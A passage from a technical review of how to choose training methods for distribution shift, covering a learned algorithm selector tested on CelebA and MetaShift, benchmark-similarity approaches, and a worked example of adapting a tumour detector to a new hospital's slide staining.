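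The selector chooses among five methods: ERM, Group DRO, repeating examples from small groups (oversampling), deleting examples from large ones (undersampling), and logit adjustment, which changes the loss to give small groups a wider margin. Jiang and Teney created training cases by resampling CelebA's celebrity photos into 720 small datasets with different shifts. They ran all five methods on each dataset and marked a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the lowest. They then trained the selector on 80% of the datasets to predict these marks.

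It was tested on the remaining CelebA datasets and on 129 datasets from MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table shows worst-group error in percent, so lower is better.

| Choice | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| Always Group DRO | 52.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
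| Always oversampling | 52.4 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 33.2 |
| Always logit adjustment | 53.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| Selector | 47.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 27.2 |
| Best algorithm for each dataset | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |

The selector beat every fixed choice, so the measured properties help predict which algorithm will perform best. It beat the best fixed choice by just over two points on CelebA, less than half of what a perfect selector would gain, and by about one point on MetaShift, less than a third of what a perfect selector would gain.

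On two other sources, Colored MNIST and Office-Home, the selector beat the algorithm that did best on the selector's training cases by 0.3 to 1.6 points. This is a weak baseline, because on CelebA it had an error of 51.3%, worse than always undersampling. A second selector, trained on datasets made from CivilComments, picked a suitable algorithm on MultiNLI 79% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

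A simple decision tree did almost as well as the neural network, and its rules are readable. It selects undersampling when the shift is severe and the dataset is not too small, logit adjustment when the shift is large but there are few examples, and ERM or oversampling when the shift is mild. These rules are consistent with the earlier finding that balancing helps most when a misleading feature dominates the data.

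The choice of algorithm mattered less than how the network was trained. All the errors in the table are for classifiers fitted on frozen features. When Jiang and Teney fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 on the CelebA datasets, the selector's error fell from 47.7% to 34.8%.

Jiang and Teney's method is little help in choosing a training algorithm for most of WILDS. In their experiments, the test groups also appear in training, the datasets based on real images and text have at most 1,000 training examples, and the candidate algorithms don't include CORAL or IRM. They leave WILDS to future work.

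Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, suggest choosing the method that performs best on the most similar benchmark. They measure similarity by how much better a group-reweighted model explains the worst test group than an ERM model does. Waterbirds and Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, both score 1.32. Yet LISA performs best on Waterbirds and reweighting performs best on Citybirds, so even a near-perfect match may not identify the best method. The score also requires labelled test examples.

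### Does the pessimistic verdict stand?

Wiles and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody can predict from the dataset alone which method will work best, and that it is unclear how a developer could identify the exact shift in an application. Later work has narrowed the first conclusion but not overturned it. *OOD-Chameleon* is an exception for datasets with a labelled attribute whose groups all appear in training. For new domains, the successful choices relied on facts from outside the dataset, such as how dyes absorb light. Wiles and colleagues likewise advise concentrating on cases where something is known about the shift. They recommend first trying alterations that resemble the real variation, then learning an alteration from the data if those fail.

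Newer studies support both the advice and the caution. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers datasets that combine several sources, where the source is correlated with the label. Changing the training distribution to remove that correlation worked best, while invariance methods gave marginal gains over ERM that varied by dataset. In this case, knowing the type of shift indicated the right kind of method.

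*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) automates the choice of invariance penalty. For each attribute, its algorithm uses a causal diagram to determine whether the useful features should be independent of the attribute unconditionally or only conditional on other variables, such as the label. But the developer has to supply the diagram and may not know every shift it should include. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that real datasets contain several natural shifts that may go unnoticed. In its experiments, pretraining, which doesn't require diagnosing the shift first, raised a ResNet-50's average score on real datasets from 52.6 to 67.8.

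### A new hospital with known stain differences and no labels

Suppose a developer has labelled slides from three hospitals and wants a tumour detector for a fourth. The developer knows that the fourth hospital stains its slides differently and can supply only unlabelled slides. The table lists what the developer would need to know.

| Question | Can the data answer it? | What the answer favours |
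|---|---|---|
| Do altered training slides cover the new stain? | Yes, from the unlabelled slides | If so, stain colour jitter; if not, a stronger version |
| Does the alteration hide signs of tumour? | Partly, from new patients at the training hospitals | If accuracy falls there, a weaker version |
| Are tumours equally common at the three hospitals? | Yes, from the labels | If not, balancing the labels within each hospital |
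| Are tumours as common at the new hospital, and at similar stages? | Not from unlabelled slides alone | If so, CORAL or DANN becomes defensible |
| Is a first model mostly right at the new hospital, without patterned mistakes? | No | If so, Noisy Student; if in doubt, pretraining on the unlabelled slides |
| Do the training hospitals outnumber the features that shift? | No, but with three hospitals it is unlikely | If so, IRM |
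| Is the new hospital a mixture of the training groups? | The stain difference suggests not | If so, Group DRO |

The first check is whether the stain colour jitter used in training covers the new hospital's stain levels. Jitter of strength $\sigma$ multiplies the amount of each dye by up to $1+\sigma$ and then adds up to $\sigma$. If training slides average 1.0 units of a dye, a strength of 0.1 reaches 1.2 units and a strength of 0.2 reaches 1.4. If the new hospital averages 1.3, its typical slide would fall outside the range of the weaker setting. A scanner that blurs the image would also need a separate augmentation.

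The frequency of tumours is harder to establish. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones at the training hospitals, and 41% of all patches at the new hospital. If the first two rates are the same at the new hospital, 30% of its patches contain tumour. If the new stain has raised the false alarm rate to 35% and the classifier still flags 90% of tumour patches, only 11% contain tumour. There is no way to tell which is true from the unlabelled slides alone. Hospital records of diagnoses and stages would help, though they describe patients rather than patches.

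The developer could also compare methods by training on two hospitals and testing on the third. This can reveal a method that fails badly, but it does not reliably show small differences between methods. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a related approach to choosing settings such as learning rates by comparing two rules. The first chose the setting that did best on ordinary validation data from all training domains. The second took the 16 best settings by the first rule and chose the one that did best, and most evenly, on left-out domains.

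Zaveri developed the second rule on two image benchmarks and fixed it before testing it on two others. Its average gain over the first rule was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), and it did worse on nine of 14 domains. Such comparisons can be unreliable, since the ranking of CORAL and ERM on Camelyon17 reversed between the validation and test hospitals.

On this evidence, I would start with ordinary training of a strong pretrained network and add stain colour jitter, since the stain difference is known and the developer can check whether the jitter covers it. I would then add pretraining on the unlabelled slides, which Qu and Xie combined with stain colour jitter to improve on the best earlier Camelyon17 result for the default network by 1.1 points. CORAL, DANN and Noisy Student depend on facts that the developer cannot verify.

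None of these checks measures accuracy at the new hospital, because that requires labels. If a pathologist labelled 200 patches, each from a different patient, and the model got 90% right, the margin of error would be about four points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, but too small to rank two good methods.
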